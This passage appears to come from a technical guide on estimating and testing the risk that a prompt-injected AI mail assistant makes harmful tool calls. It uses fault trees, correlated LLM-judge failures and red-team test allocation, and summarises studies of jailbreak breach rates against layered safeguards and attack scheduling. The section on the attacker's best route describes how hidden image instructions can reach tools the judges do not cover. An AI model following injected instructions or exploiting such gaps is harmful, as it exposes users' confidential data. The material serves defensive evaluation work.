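A user who rejected all 25 would leave a joint miss rate of 0.011 and a hazard probability of 0.000103. Approving all 25 would raise the joint miss rate to 0.055 and the hazard probability to 0.000324. If the user wrongly approved one in five, the hazard probability would be about 0.000147, so the team should include the user's decision in the tree as a basic event and test it. Yang had no data on human reviewers.

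### The revised hazard and the revised split

With Haiku and Opus as the judges, the measured joint miss rate of 0.052 replaces the product 0.105 × 0.105:

- nothing stops the call: 0.052 + 0.01 − (0.052 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0615
- a harmful call runs: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.0615 ≈ 0.000307

The hazard probability is almost three times the baseline of 0.000105. Sampling error in the joint miss rate alone gives the hazard probability a range of about 0.00022 to 0.00041, which is still well above the baseline.

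The new figure also changes the ranking. The Fussell-Vesely importance of the uncovered routes, their share of the hazard, falls from 0.48 to 0.16. Connecting every tool to the judges would now remove 15% of the hazard instead of 47%, because harmful calls that reach the judges are much more likely to get past both.

To revise the budget for measuring the hazard, the team can treat the pair of judges as one item with a failure probability of 0.052. One test of the pair means giving one harmful call to both judges. The earlier allocation formula, in which B is an item's Birnbaum importance, then gives these shares:

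| Item | B | √(p(1 − p)) | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (a) | 0.0031 | 0.300 | 20% | 24% |
| Main model (m) | 0.0061 | 0.218 | 29% | 35% |
| Both judges | 0.0050 | 0.222 | 20% | 29% |
| Uncovered routes (u) | 0.0047 | 0.099 | 31% | 12% |

The uncovered routes drop from first place to last, although their Birnbaum importance has hardly changed. An error in the filter's or the main model's rate now matters three times as much, because each harmful call they let through is three times as likely to run.

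Out of 2,000 tests, 481 would go to the filter, 699 to the main model, 574 to the pair of judges and 246 to the uncovered routes. This split counts a test of the pair as one test, although it uses two judge runs. If each test of the pair instead uses two units of budget and every other test uses one, 2,000 units cover 430 tests of the filter, 625 of the main model, 362 of the pair and 220 of the uncovered routes.

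The plan for finding and repairing faults also changes. Under the same assumptions, including equal detection rates, the filter and the main model would get about 696 tests each, and the pair of judges would get 608. The uncovered routes would get only the quick check of the tool list.

Testing both judges on the same calls matters much more than finding the exact split. The first plan gave each judge 202 tests. If both judges had received the same 202 calls, the standard error of the hazard probability would have been about 0.000108, compared with 0.000096 for the best split of the same budget. With two different sets of 202 calls, the team could not have counted any joint misses and would probably have reported a hazard probability near 0.0001.

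Optimal allocation originally lowered the standard error by 9%, or 0.0000034, compared with equal shares. Assuming that the judges were independent made the hazard estimate too low by about 0.0002, roughly sixty times that reduction. A team with time for only one refinement should measure the judges' joint misses rather than optimize the allocation.

### Replacing a judge with rules

If the developers replaced one judge with Yang's rule layer and kept Opus as the other, 1.3% of harmful calls would get past both gates. The hazard probability would fall from 0.000307 to about 0.000114, close to the original baseline, even though the rule layer is less accurate than the judge it replaces.

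The improvement may be smaller in practice. Yang's actions came from three collections, and 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses were in the smallest, which had 87 harmful actions. The judges did well on that collection, so pooling it with the other two makes the rule layer's misses look less related to the judges' misses than they are within each collection.

The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of a miss by Opus are when the rule layer has also missed, and it equals 1 if the two are independent. It was 0.86 in the pooled data but 2.18 after Yang allowed for differences between collections. The second figure is still compatible with independence, but the data can't establish it. With an odds ratio of 2.18, about 2.4% of calls would get past both gates and the hazard probability would be about 0.00017, which is still much lower than with two judges.

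A larger concern is that the rules may not fit the job. Those 46 misses were 52.9% of the harmful actions in the smallest collection, which covers areas such as cloud identity and databases that the standard rules were not written for. If a rule layer missed 52.9% of the mail assistant's harmful calls, independently of a judge that missed 10.5%, then 5.6% of those calls would get past both. The hazard probability would be about 0.000325, slightly worse than with two coupled judges, because the rule layer's high miss rate would outweigh the benefit of its independence.

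All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer. Yang also tested the gates on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rule layer missed 431 of them and the three judges missed between 336 and 407 each, counting "review" as a miss. On these snippets, pairs of a judge and the rule layer were only about halfway between full coupling and independence, though still less coupled than pairs of judges.

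Nobody in the study adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the 1.3% applies to a fixed collection of harmful actions and is not a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. A rule layer also stops some legitimate work. Yang's raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions in two of the collections. The mail assistant's tree leaves out false alarms because its top event covers only harmful calls.

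### Coupling between the filter and the main model

Like the judges, the filter and the main model may fail together, because a well-disguised instruction might both get past the filter and persuade the model. The tree therefore defines m as the rate at which the model follows instructions that the filter has missed, but measuring that rate takes many documents. If the filter catches 90% of hostile documents, 700 documents leave only about 70 for testing the main model. A team might be tempted to test the model on all 700 instead, but that would not measure m.

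Suppose it did, found a rate of 0.05, and multiplied this by the filter's miss rate of 0.10. If φ between the two were 0.3, the true probability that both fail would be

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0246

This is 4.9 times the product, 0.005. The main model would follow about a quarter of the instructions that got past the filter, rather than one in twenty. With the coupled judges, the hazard probability would also be 4.9 times as high, rising from 0.000307 to about 0.0015. Together, the two independence assumptions would have understated the hazard probability by a factor of more than fourteen.

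The value of 0.3 is invented, but it is lower than the 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. Sorting documents by where the instruction appears might not reveal a correlation of that size. In the earlier example, the differences between email bodies, attachments and images produced a φ of only about 0.03.

To measure φ directly, the team can record the filter's verdict on each document but let every document through to the main model. With 480 hostile documents, the team should see two or three joint failures if the components are independent and about 12 if φ is 0.3. All 480 documents also count towards the 481 tests of the filter in the revised plan. They all count towards the 699 tests of the main model only if the two components are roughly independent. Otherwise, only the documents that the filter missed count towards the 699.

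## Testing components or testing the whole system

Component tests give fairly precise estimates, but those estimates rely on the fault tree. Testing the assembled system avoids that reliance but rarely produces a failure. In 2,000 tests of the complete mail assistant, the team should expect 0.2 harmful calls if the judges fail independently and 0.6 if they are as strongly coupled as Haiku and Opus. The team would most likely see no harmful calls, with a probability of 81% in the independent case and 54% in the coupled one, so these tests could not distinguish the two cases. The team would need about 30,000 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving the same 200 harmful calls to both judges would reveal the coupling with far fewer tests.

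### Random error and errors in the tree

*Optimum combination of full system and subsystem tests* (2009) compares test plans by their mean squared error, which is the variance of the reliability estimate plus the square of its bias. The variance comes from running a limited number of tests, and the bias comes from a wrong model of how the parts combine, such as one that leaves out a part or treats dependent parts as independent. Running more component tests reduces the variance but not the bias.

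*Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that fires heat-seeking missiles. The system has nine subsystems, all of which must work. Multiplying their success rates gave a reliability of 0.954, but the complete system worked in only 191 of 205 tests, or 0.932. The difference could be due to chance, since the full-system figure has a standard error of about 0.018. Combining the subsystem and full-system data gave an estimate of 0.941.

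They also planned a test programme for this aircraft, assuming that the model might be wrong by 0.05. A set of nine subsystem tests cost a quarter as much as one full-system test. The team could reach the required accuracy with 29 full-system tests alone. The cheapest mixture they compared, 22 full-system tests and 21 sets of subsystem tests, cost only 6% less.

Component tests have a much larger advantage for the mail assistant, because the assembled system fails so rarely. With 2,000 units of budget, the best split between the components and the pair of judges gives a standard error of 0.000096, compared with 0.00039 for 2,000 tests of the assembled system. Testing the assembled system would give the smaller typical error only if the true hazard probability were above about 0.001, more than three times the tree's figure of 0.000307. The tree's figure could be too low by that much, since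 coupling between the filter and the main model made the hazard probability 4.9 times as high in the earlier example.

A program that plans tests may not account for the possibility that the fault tree is missing a branch. Hamada and colleagues chose tests with a genetic algorithm that treated the tree as correct, so the value it assigned to testing the top event did not include the chance of exposing a missing branch.

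Merging component and whole-system data can also hide an error in the fault tree. Maranzano and Spall altered the data for a reactor's cooling system so that the component tests implied one failure in about 6,800 demands, while the whole system failed 5 of 500 tests. Their method reconciled these results mainly by lowering the estimated reliability of one valve from 0.990 to 0.938. The valve had passed 99 of its 100 tests, and a valve with a reliability of 0.938 would do that well only about 1% of the time. A team should therefore compare the estimate from component tests with the results of whole-system tests before combining the data.

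### Three ways to measure a seven-layer stack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared separate and assembled tests of safeguards around a language model. Its main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers used seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text in a prompt
- a guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes that read the target model's internal activity
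- an extra system prompt that encourages the target to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote

An automated attacker, which knew what safeguards it faced, tried to get the target to comply with 100 harmful requests. The researchers counted a breach when the target gave a harmful answer, and they repeated each attack three times. They distinguished three quantities that people often confuse:

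| Quantity | What it measures | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Whether an attacker can get the same request past each of two layers, using a different prompt for each | One email gets a request for a contract past the filter, and another gets it past a judge |
| Joint failure | Whether the same prompt gets past both layers | One email gets past both |
| Assembled breach rate | How often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack | A harmful call runs |

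The AND gate in a fault tree requires the joint failure rate, which can be low even when the shared vulnerability is high. Neither quantity determines the breach rate of the assembled system, because an attacker must get past every layer at once and some layers change the input to later ones.

To see how much of the shared vulnerability came from the attack itself, the researchers ran it three times against the target with no safeguards, as a control. The average correlation (φ) between the breaches in any two of these runs was 0.62. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest value was only 0.03 above the control, far less than the uncertainty. Without the control, these figures would have looked like evidence that the safeguards had the same weaknesses. Most of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between the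 requests.

To measure joint failure, the researchers gave the same 800 prompts to every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a φ of 1.00 only because neither blocked anything, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. A high block rate can also be misleading. On a second target, Llama-2-7b-chat, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The mail assistant's filter would have the same problem if it mainly caught clumsy instructions that the main model would have ignored. Testers can detect both problems by running the same inputs with no safeguards.

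### Predicted and measured breach rates

The researchers predicted the breach rate of each stack by counting the requests that had got past every one of its layers in separate attacks. They then attacked the assembled stack:

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
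| Both text filters | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A probe and the extra system prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| A text filter and the aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The seven-layer result is a weak test of the prediction method, because the guard model blocked almost everything. In the other five stacks, the predicted breach rate was too low. The six layers together achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over the best single layer, and no pair did better than its best member. Multiplying the six breach rates would have given a much worse prediction, about 0.14, partly because each rate already reflects the target's own refusals, so multiplying them would count those refusals six times.

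The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain part of it. An attack sometimes fails on a request by chance, and a single failure removes that request from the prediction. On the unprotected model, each attack succeeded for about 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62, two attacks would both succeed for only about 67%. That drop of 7 percentage points is similar to the gaps for the four pairs, even though no safeguards were present. The two text filters blocked almost none of these attacks, so they had little opportunity to interact. With six layers, chance and grading errors can remove a request at more points.

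The results on harmless prompts are better evidence of interaction between the layers, because they involved no attack. When the researchers tested the seven layers separately on 100 harmless prompts, 60 prompts triggered a refusal from at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Even if the layers' refusals had been statistically independent, the total would have been only about 81.

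Layers that alter the target's input can cause this. The extra system prompt changes the target's instructions, and the aggregator rewords the prompt. The target may refuse when both changes are present even if it would answer with either one alone. Tests of separate layers never include both changes.

The mail assistant would have a similar problem if its filter deleted suspicious sentences instead of blocking the whole document. If the filter removed most of a hidden instruction but left enough for the main model to follow, the judges would see a harmful call without the text that made it suspicious, and their miss rates on complete documents would no longer apply. If their joint miss rate doubled from 0.052 to 0.104, the hazard probability would rise from 0.000307 to about 0.00056.

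The exact rates from the study may not apply to current systems. Both targets were small models from 2023, and the attacks were direct harmful requests, not instructions hidden in documents. The guard model's breach rate also rose from 0.03 to 0.19 under a different automated attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. But the six-layer prediction was again too low on Llama-2-7b-chat, at 0.013 compared with a measured 0.063.

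The grader also made errors. When it judged the same response twice, it changed its verdict on whether there was a breach 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, most of them hard to judge, and found 494 breaches where the automated graders had found 402. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between the guard model's 0.03 and the unprotected model's 0.74, but they matter when comparing the weaker safeguards.

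### Starting after a partial failure

A guardrail that classifies isolated actions well may add little protection during a complete task. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails for AI agents that operate a computer. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions correctly. In 45 complete tasks, however, it reduced unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks. The sample is small, but the guardrail was also much less accurate on actions taken from these riskier tasks than on the full set.

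Their method of building test cases is useful for red teams. They interrupted real runs after two or four steps, recorded the screen state, and had a model propose the next action. This produced 217 of the 324 actions, each set in a situation that an agent had actually reached.

The mail assistant's team could test the real gateway, with both judges attached, by sending it harmful calls that the main model has already proposed. The filter and the main model both fail on one hostile document in 200, so starting after their failures makes harmful outcomes 200 times as common in the tests. In 500 such tests, the team should expect about 10 harmful calls to run if the judges are independent and about 31 if they are coupled like Haiku and Opus. It can then multiply the measured rate by 1/200 to get the hazard probability.

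This test covers the gateway's rules as well as the judges. If the gateway runs calls that only one judge approves, the count includes the extra harmful calls, even if the fault tree has the wrong gate. As in other tests of the judges, the calls should be ones the main model proposed, not ones the team wrote by hand.

### Inserting faults

Another option, which engineers usually call fault injection, is to make a component fail on purpose and follow the effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes it as a standard way to evaluate the resilience of dependable systems. Researchers now apply it to AI agents too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 runs of five agent systems, with faults such as corrupted tool outputs and bypassed guardrails. It pairs runs that contain a fault with fault-free runs on the same input, which helps to separate the effect of the fault from the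 difficulty of the task. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for finding out whether a local fault spreads.

In the mail assistant, the team could force judge 1 to approve a harmful call that judge 2 normally blocks. If the call runs, either the gateway does not require both approvals or judge 1's verdict has influenced judge 2. The team could tell which from the records of judge 2's verdicts. A few dozen tests may be enough, because the team does not have to wait for judge 1 to fail naturally. The team would still need to measure judge 1's miss rate separately.

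Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into question-answering systems made of several AI agents. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This is a reason to test the mail assistant first with a misleading summary that both judges read, and then with an error that only one of them sees.

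Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent responded to errors and combined the results to predict the effect on the whole system. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but were less reliable for the size of the effect. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model built from component measurements may therefore be more useful for ranking risks than for calculating the probability of a hazard, although this study measured changes in answers, not harmful actions.

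Fault insertion can also show that a component works for a different reason than the tree assumes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that predict the consequences of an action before an agent takes it. These guardrails sometimes still improved safety when their predictions were corrupted. In such a case, a tree that treated wrong predictions as the guardrail's main failure would misdirect testing.

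A team interpreting the effect of an inserted fault should consider when evidence against the false information became available. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents false information in 1,191 runs. In one kind of test, a tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight booking. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The agent had that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of these runs, so the other 27 do not show an agent ignoring a contradiction at that point. If a judge approves a call after reading a misleading summary, the mail assistant's team should record whether the judge could also see the original document.

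When a harmful call runs in a test of the complete system, its cause may be hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked language models to find the cause of failures from the logs of multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, instead replayed failed runs and corrected one step at a time until the outcome changed. The mail assistant's team could do the same with the judges' verdicts. If both judges passed a harmful call, correcting either verdict should stop it. If the call still runs, the tree has a wrong gate or a missing route.

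Each kind of test removes a different assumption from the hazard estimate:

| Test | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|
| A component on inputs that got past earlier components | The component does as well on these inputs as on typical ones |
| Both judges on the same calls | The judges fail independently |
| The gateway and judges together, starting from harmful calls | The tree describes the gateway's rules correctly |
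| An inserted fault | The failure affects other components only as the tree shows |
| The complete system | The tree includes every route to the harm and every interaction |

Tests of the whole system can check the last assumption only for failures common enough to appear during testing. They still depend on realistic inputs and an accurate grader.

### Dividing 2,000 units between the levels

One reasonable rule is to test the largest part of the system that should produce at least ten failures within its share of the budget. Ten failures give a standard error of about a third of the estimated rate. The whole mail assistant would produce 0.6 failures in 2,000 tests. The filter and main model together would produce ten, but would use the entire budget. The gateway and judges together need about 160 tests to produce ten failures if the tests start from harmful calls. The team should therefore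 test the filter and the main model separately, and the gateway and judges as one subsystem.

Suppose a test of the gateway and judges costs two units, because it runs two models, and every other test costs one. The team first sets aside 300 units for open-ended attacks on the complete system, as in the earlier plan. The square-root formula then divides the other 1,700 units:

| Test | Units | Tests | Expected failures |
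|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 396 | 396 | 40 |
| Main model, on documents that the filter missed | 575 | 575 | 29 |
| Gateway and both judges, on harmful calls | 729 | 364 | 22 |

The standard error of the hazard probability is about 0.000096. The earlier plan needed all 2,000 units to reach the same standard error, because it tested the uncovered routes separately from the judges.

The team can send the filter's 396 test documents through the complete system with little extra work, since the filter stops nine out of ten. If the team draws these documents from the operational profile, the tree predicts only 0.12 harmful calls among them. If the tree were right, one harmful call would have an 11% probability, which is low enough to justify replaying the run. Two would have a probability below 1% and would strongly suggest that the tree is wrong. Finding none would be weak evidence, because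 the 3/n bound would still allow a hazard probability of 0.0076.

The formula determines only how to divide the 1,700 units. The threshold of ten failures, the 300 units for open-ended attacks and the choice of starting states are matters of judgement. The number of units each test uses is also an assumption. To find 575 documents that the filter misses, the team has to screen about 5,750. If this screening adds one unit to each main-model test, the formula's ratio of main-model tests to filter tests falls by about 30%.

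If the team suspects that components interact, for example because the filter rewrites documents, it should put more effort into testing the complete system. Maranzano and Spall's method can help calculate how much more, but the team first has to guess how wrong the fault tree might be.

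## Adjusting for attackers and for incoming results

The mail assistant's hazard probability of 0.000307 is an average over hostile documents. It assumes that a tenth of them hide the instruction in an image and that 1% of the harmful calls go to tools the judges do not cover. Attackers control both shares. An attacker who notices that calendar invitations run without approval may use only those, and the average would then no longer describe the documents the assistant receives.

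### The best route on a single attempt

An attack route here means a place to hide the instruction combined with a tool for the assistant to call. The earlier rates for the filter and the main model give the chance that one document leads to a harmful call, if the model follows instructions equally often whichever tool they name:

| Where the instruction is | Usual mix of tools | Tool that the judges do not cover |
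|---|---|---|
| Body of the email | 0.00006 | 0.001 |
| Attachment | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Image | 0.0020 | 0.032 |

The attacker's best route is to put a request for a calendar invitation in an image. This succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.08 × 1 = 0.032, about 104 times the average. The attacker has picked the cut set {a, m, u} and made u certain. This route adds little to the average because only about one hostile document in 1,000 would combine an image with an uncovered tool by chance.

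The value of a repair also depends on who is attacking. Connecting every tool to the judges lowers the average hazard probability by only 15%, but lowers the success rate of the best route by 95%, from 0.032 to 0.032 × 0.052 ≈ 0.0017. Some of that gain would disappear if the attacker learned which calls are hard for the judges. In the earlier example, a quarter of the hard calls got past both judges, so the best route's success rate would rise to 0.008.

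### Many attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker who sends the usual mix needs about 2,250 documents for an even chance of success, while one who uses the best route needs 22.

Attempts at the same goal are rarely independent, however. Suppose the attacker wants one particular thing, such as the latest contract. The main model might never carry out four-fifths of such requests, however the attacker words them, and each attempt at the others might succeed 16% of the time. The average over all requests is still 0.032, but repetition now helps much less:

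| Attempts | Usual mix, independent | Best route, independent | Best route, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The correct formula is 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where E is the average over requests. For two attempts, the chance that both fail is (1 − p̄)² + Var(p), where p̄ is the average success rate. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs has the same form. Varying difficulty helps the attacker by making two judges miss the same call more often, but it also makes two attempts at the same request fail together more often, which lowers the attacker's chance of success.

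An attacker who will settle for any confidential file can exceed the ceiling of 0.20 by changing the request after each failure. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for language models that attempt problems repeatedly. They show that the best way to solve the most problems with a fixed number of attempts is to try each problem once, drop those that are solved and then start another round. Each failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so an attempt on a fresh problem is more likely to succeed. Red-teamers who want to break as many different requests as possible could use the same policy.

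The proof assumes that the solver learns nothing from a failure, but human attackers learn. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 10% for an attacker who doesn't improve. Refusals can speed up this learning. If the assistant replies that a filter removed an attachment, the attacker knows which component to work on next. A test of repeated attempts should therefore show the red team the same messages an outsider would see.

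### The dispute over terrorism risk

Security analysts have argued for years about whether to assign probabilities to an attacker's choices. Much of the argument concerned an assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. It used an event tree, a diagram that traces a decision forward to its possible consequences, and experts supplied a probability for each choice the terrorists might make.

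The US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against using it. Its committee wrote that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee proposed three alternatives, including a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds to what is visible, and the defender reacts to the attack. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who sat on the committee, objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that multiplying a small probability for every choice makes each scenario look negligible, and pointed out that terrorists do not pick their targets at random.

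Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula behind many such assessments, partly because it ignores correlations between its three factors. He preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which an attacker has two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. If the attacker knows only these figures, B is the obvious choice, and defending against B alone saves more lives. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is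 a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to A. Defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, fewer than the 576,000 saved by splitting the defence.

Their second example shows how attack records can be misleading. In invented data, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so A looks more dangerous. But most of the A attacks came from skilled attackers, who succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B. Unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A defence against A would therefore push both groups towards the method that works better for them. The mail assistant's logs could be misleading in the same way if the most capable attackers preferred attachments.

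Ezell, Bennett and colleagues are among the defenders of probability. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), they argue that every probability is conditional, and that an analyst can assign probabilities based on current defences, motives and capabilities, then reassess them when the defences change. They also note that it is hard to tell whether attackers have noticed a new defence. They think no single model is enough, and that decision models built from the terrorist's point of view have limitations too. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot condition on knowledge that only the attacker has.

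A red team could follow the defenders' advice by giving each type of attacker its own probability. If 5% of hostile documents came from people who know the best route and the rest followed the usual mix, the mail assistant's hazard probability would be 0.95 × 0.000307 + 0.05 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0019, about six times the average. But nobody has measured that 5% share, and it could rise quickly if someone published the route.

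Still, a red team is much better placed than an analyst of bioterrorism, because it can do the attacker's research on the real system, thousands of times. If it can find out which route works best, it doesn't have to guess which one an attacker would prefer. For routes it may have missed, Brown and Cox sensibly advise choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows.

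### A rule for the attacker's best route

For each route, the team can use test results to calculate a 95% upper limit on the success rate, which is the highest rate that is still plausible. An attacker who knows the system uses the route with the highest true rate, so the team's bound on that attacker's success is the largest of these limits. Only testing the route with the largest limit can lower this bound, so the next test should go to that route.

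Suppose the results so far are:

| Route | Successful attacks | Tests | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.076 |
| Attachment | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Link preview | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.139 |

The team tests the link preview next, although no attack on it has succeeded. If the attacks keep failing, its upper limit drops below that of the image after about 20 more tests, and the team returns to the image. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to choose test questions for language models. The score is the observed failure rate plus a bonus that shrinks as tests accumulate, and it determines how the budget is split between new topics and variations on known failures. For one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share spent on new topics ranged from 36% to 76% across five benchmarks, so a fixed split would have suited some of them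 poorly.

Whether this rule beats the one based on average hazard depends on how many attackers choose their route. Suppose the developers can either connect every tool to the judges or halve the judges' joint miss rate. On the usual mix, halving the miss rate is better, since it removes 42% of the hazard and connecting the tools removes 15%. But halving the miss rate does nothing against an attacker who sends images that ask for calendar invitations. Connecting the tools is better overall if more than about one hostile document in 370 comes from such an attacker, which is a low threshold for an assistant that outsiders can reach by email.

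The average is the better guide when nobody is choosing a route, as with harmless documents that happen to confuse the assistant, or when attackers send the same message to thousands of companies without looking at the results. The best-route rule also becomes impractical if a team lists routes too finely, because every untested route has an upper limit of 1 and the team will never finish its first round. The team has to group similar routes and leave out those beyond any likely attacker's reach. If some routes lead to worse harm, it can multiply each upper limit by a severity score.

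It takes more tests to demonstrate protection against an attacker who can choose the route than to demonstrate protection on average. If 2,000 tests drawn from the usual mix produce no failures, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.0015. If those tests are instead divided equally among six routes, the upper bound for the attacker's best route is 0.009.

### Revising the plan between batches

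A team that measures average hazard can also improve its plan as results arrive. After each batch of tests, it updates the probability of every event, recalculates the Birnbaum importances, applies the square-root formula to the whole budget, and subtracts the tests it has already run.

Suppose the team has run the first 500 of its 2,000 tests under the plan for coupled judges, and finds that the main model follows 10% of the instructions that reach it rather than 5%. The other estimates are unchanged:

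| Item | Original plan | Already run | Revised total | Still to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 481 | 120 | 540 | 420 |
| Main model | 699 | 175 | 540 | 365 |
| Both judges | 574 | 144 | 644 | 500 |
| Uncovered routes | 246 | 61 | 276 | 215 |

The main model now gets fewer tests, even though it did worse than expected. When twice as many harmful calls get past it, an error in the estimated rate of any other component matters twice as much, while the main model's own Birnbaum importance stays the same. A team that wanted to repair the assistant would instead give the main model more attention.

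The team should decide when to stop before it starts testing, because choosing a convenient moment later can make almost any component look safe. For instance, it could stop once the interval for the hazard probability lies entirely above or below the level at which it would delay a release. Sixty clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 0.05 on a component's failure probability. But if the team restarts its count after every failure, a component that fails exactly 5% of the time will reach 60 clean tests in a row after about 410 tests on average. Restarting the count is legitimate only if the developers have changed the component.

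### Thompson sampling in small numbers

Thompson sampling is another way to choose which route to test next. The team keeps a Beta distribution for each route's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and tests the route with the highest draw. It then updates that route's distribution with the result and draws again. Each route gets tests in proportion to the current probability that it has the highest success rate.

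Suppose there are three routes and each starts from Beta(1, 1):

| Route | Results so far | Distribution | Chance of the next test | Chance after one failed attack on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 success in 4 | Beta(2, 4) | 29% | 45% |
| B | 0 successes in 4 | Beta(1, 5) | 7% | 11% |
| C | untested | Beta(1, 1) | 64% | 43% |

In one round, the draws might be 0.28 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.61 for C, so the team tests C. If the attack fails, C's distribution becomes Beta(1, 2) and A becomes the most likely choice. B still gets an occasional test, so four failures at the start do not rule it out permanently.

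### Thirty attacks and five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the October 2026 study, tested four methods of ordering 30 known attacks. Each method could make up to five attempts per harmful request and stopped at the first success. All four started from the attacks' success rates on an earlier set of requests, and the first used only those rates. The second added guidance from a language model that read descriptions of the attacks and the target. The third was Thompson sampling with feedback from earlier requests, and the fourth combined the guidance with the feedback.

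The researchers tried three target models without added defences, then put three defences around one of them, GPT-5.2. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct what a prompt is really asking for, SmoothLLM compares the model's answers to altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard is a model that detects harmful content. The percentages of requests with at least one success in five attempts were:

| Target | Old rates only | With guidance | With feedback | With both |
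|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90 | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 62 | 67 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 51 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 19 | 28 | 25 | 35 |

Without added defences, it was hard to improve on an attack order based on the old success rates. When the researchers withheld those rates, the first method had to use a random order, and its result on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. Thompson sampling fell only from 78% to 64%, because it could learn the order as it went. Learning was a disadvantage where the old order was already good. On Gemma, Thompson sampling succeeded at the first attempt for 50% of requests, compared with 59% for the fixed order, because it used some attempts on attacks that had done worse before.

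Adding LlamaGuard as a defence made the old ranking of attacks out of date. The top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Guidance and feedback together then achieved nearly twice the success rate of the old order. Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because Thompson sampling's results varied by 2 to 8 points depending on the order of the requests.

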